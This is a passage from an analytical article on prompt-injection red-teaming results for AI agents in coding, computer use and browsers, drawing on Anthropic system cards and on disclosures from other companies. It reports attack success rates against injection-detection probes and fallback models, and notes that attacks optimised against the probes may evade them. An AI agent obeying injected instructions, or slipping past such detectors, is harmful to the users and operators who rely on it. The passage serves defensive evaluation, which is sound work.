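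| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 84.9% | 17.0% | 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 | 35 |
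| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.3% | 37.5% | 40 | 40 |

The probes reduced successful attempts by 80% for Opus 5, but for Sonnet 5 by only 19% with thinking and 7% without. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the attacks that work on Sonnet 5 are evidently harder for the probes to recognise. As a result, when neither model uses thinking, Sonnet 5 is safer without the probes but Opus 5 is safer with them.

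The probes had much less effect on the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Even with probes, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker with a success rate of 18.2% needs between five and six attempts on average, compared with about one without the probes. The extra attempts help the defender only if someone notices them. Anthropic considers this version of Shade a stress test, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task they will target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

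The older version of Shade succeeded less often, and the probes again prevented most of its successes. Its success rate fell from 9.3% to 2.1% for Fable 5.1, and from 2.7% to 0.4% for Opus 5 with thinking. For Sonnet 5 without thinking, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, but this difference of about four attempts in 8,000 is probably due to chance.

These results may overstate how well the probes would work against a determined attacker. Anthropic reports no training of Shade against the probes themselves, and a probe can miss far more attacks when someone optimises them against it, as in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*

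### When the fallback model answers

Fable 5.1's coding results mostly reflect the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks often triggered the cybersecurity classifier, so Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Since 57% of all attempts succeeded, the attacks must have worked on nearly 90% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

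None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8, because the classifier sent Opus 4.8 the ones that looked most like cyberattacks, and those may have been the most effective. The probes' apparent benefit for Fable 5.1, a drop from 56.9% to 12.8%, therefore mainly shows how well they protect Opus 4.8.

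The fallback also explains why Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker. In that test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, but only 57% of those sent to Opus 5. A safeguard against one risk had made the product more vulnerable to another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Computer use

The probes added much less in computer use. Anthropic ran Shade on 14 test cases, again with 200 attempts at each.

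| Model | No probes | Probes on |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 3.29% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% |

Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without the probes, and the rate was the same with them. That is too few successes to tell whether the probes would have helped. The evidence from Fable 5 is slightly clearer. Without the probes, 2.50% of attacks on it succeeded, and the probes prevented less than a quarter of these. Moving to Fable 5.1 lowered the rate to 0.07% even without the probes, so most of the improvement in this setting came from the change of model. The probes may help less here because a computer-use agent reads much of its input as screenshots.

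Safeguards also had a modest effect on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on it in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with thinking on. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The same report gives Opus 4.6 an attack success rate of zero in coding, even without safeguards. A few months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in every coding scenario against the newer Opus 5. A score of zero therefore applies only to the attacks in that test. Because the attackers were different, the two results don't show that Opus 5 is the weaker model.

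### Browser agents

The largest gains from safeguards are in browser agents. Anthropic compared four models in its Chrome extension, using an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. It tested each model without safeguards, with the existing safeguards, and with improved ones.

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
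| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

This design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards. Without safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adding the improved safeguards cut it to 1.9%. The safeguards helped more than the better model, but only after Anthropic improved them, since the old ones stopped just 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5.

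A rate of 1.4% is still a practical risk because, as Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 1.4% of the agents reading the email obeyed it, the attacker would control 14 of them.

Safeguards made an even bigger difference to Opus 4.8. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model used thinking. The 31.5% and Opus 4.5's 8.0% come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack. On the same test as Opus 4.8, the earlier Sonnet 4.6 was hijacked in 50.7% of attempts without safeguards.

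Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The safeguarded version used auto mode, which combines the probes with the check on tool calls.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 |
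| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0 |

Auto mode stopped all 29 attempts that had succeeded against Fable 5.1, 21 of which had come through a fallback model. But these results don't show how much the probes contributed, because Anthropic switched both layers on at once. The attacks also came from tests on another model, so the results are weak evidence of how auto mode would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. There were no breaches in 110 environments, but that is a small sample. If the environments are independent, the true breach rate could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence, because 0.973¹¹⁰ is just under 0.05.

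Tests of Opus 5 show how quickly a finding of no successful attacks can become outdated. The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, and its headline suggested that the problem might be solved. In a later set of 110 environments, attacks succeeded in seven with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

### Newer models and corrected results

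Gray Swan discovered that some runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used thinking, because the default setting had changed. The Fable 5.1 card has the corrected Shade results, so its figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are the better ones to use when comparing cards.

Anthropic has released several models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Pogorelec writes that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, and that Anthropic again published those results with and without probes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the Fable 5.2 system card, which also has a section on prompt injection.

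Cheaper models may also make it affordable to run the second check on more outputs. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. An operator who used it to examine flagged tool outputs could afford a more sensitive first filter, which would flag more outputs and catch more injections.

### What other companies disclose

Other companies have published less about how much their detectors add to a finished product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has one section on prompt injection, according to VentureBeat. It covers known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. A score on known attacks can compare one OpenAI model with the next, but it doesn't measure how well the product resists new ones.

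Microsoft combines measures including hardened system prompts, spotlighting and the Prompt Shields classifier, which is connected to its Defender for Cloud security product, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which tracks where information comes from and applies fixed rules to it, so its protection doesn't depend on recognising an injection. The best public figures for Prompt Shields are still those from the LLMail-Inject contest.

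Google's 2025 report on Gemini discloses more than Anthropic's cards. It gives separate results for each detector, tests them against attackers who adapted to them, and includes the retrieved-data classifier's high false-positive rates. But these experiments tested defences individually, so they don't show how well the combination in Google's current products works.

### The missing false-positive rates

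Anthropic doesn't report a false-positive rate for its injection probes with any of the Fable 5.1 results, or how many ordinary tasks its agents complete with the probes on. Without these, we can't tell from the attack success rates whether a detector is accurate, because one that flagged every tool output would reduce the rate to zero. For the same reason, the gap between the old and improved safeguards in Chrome could come from a better detector, a lower threshold on the existing one, or both.

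In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it is working to reduce the false-positive rate of its classifiers that guard against cyberattacks. The injection probes may raise fewer false alarms, but results for other detectors vary too widely to estimate their rate. An operator can measure the rate for its own agent by running harmless tasks with the probes on and counting the flags, if the product reports them.
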